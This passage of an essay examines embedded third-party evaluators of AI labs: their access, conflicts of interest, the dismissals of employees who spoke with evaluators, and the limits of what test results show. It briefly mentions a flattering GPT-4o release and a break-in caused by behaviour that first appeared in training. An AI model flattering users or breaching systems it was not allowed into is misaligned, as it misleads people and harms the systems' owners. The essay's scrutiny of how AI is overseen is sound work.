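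Transluce's work is probably the most relevant to the gaps between research and use. Its first assessment looks for subjects that OpenAI's tests leave out. A second, planned for early 2027, would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. That information might have been useful before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts.

But these arrangements mostly bring outsiders closer to the developer. OpenAI's initial assessments concern training and internal use, and METR can't see customer data at Anthropic. Evaluators could learn a lot about how a model behaves in the company's systems without learning what happens when a hospital connects the model to its own leaflets. Better access doesn't remove the transfer gap either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very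 difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested.

It is too early to know whether embedded evaluators prevent harm, but earlier work shows that outsiders can criticise a company and still get access. METR's *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk. It objected to a survey on the use of Anthropic's models, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its most extensive access so far.

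### The costs of working closely with a company

An evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if the company doesn't pay it. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it free access to models. Either company could decline to renew the arrangement, because no law requires it to host evaluators.

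Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. This rule would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude some firms with the money and staff to do the work, and the remaining non-profits would need funding.

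Employees may also become more cautious about what they tell outsiders. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. Whoever is right, employees who have heard about the dismissals may hesitate to mention problems to evaluators, who depend on such conversations to learn what they have overlooked.

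Working closely with an AI company can also influence which problems researchers think are worth studying. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug models during training, which is useful but prioritizes those researchers' needs. Anthropic says the outside teams in its data pilot chose questions that its own staff would not have thought of, so a company can limit this effect by letting outsiders choose what to study.

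Usage data is similarly biased towards the present, because it records how people use existing products. The behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in first appeared in OpenAI's training runs, so researchers could have read every customer conversation that spring without finding it.
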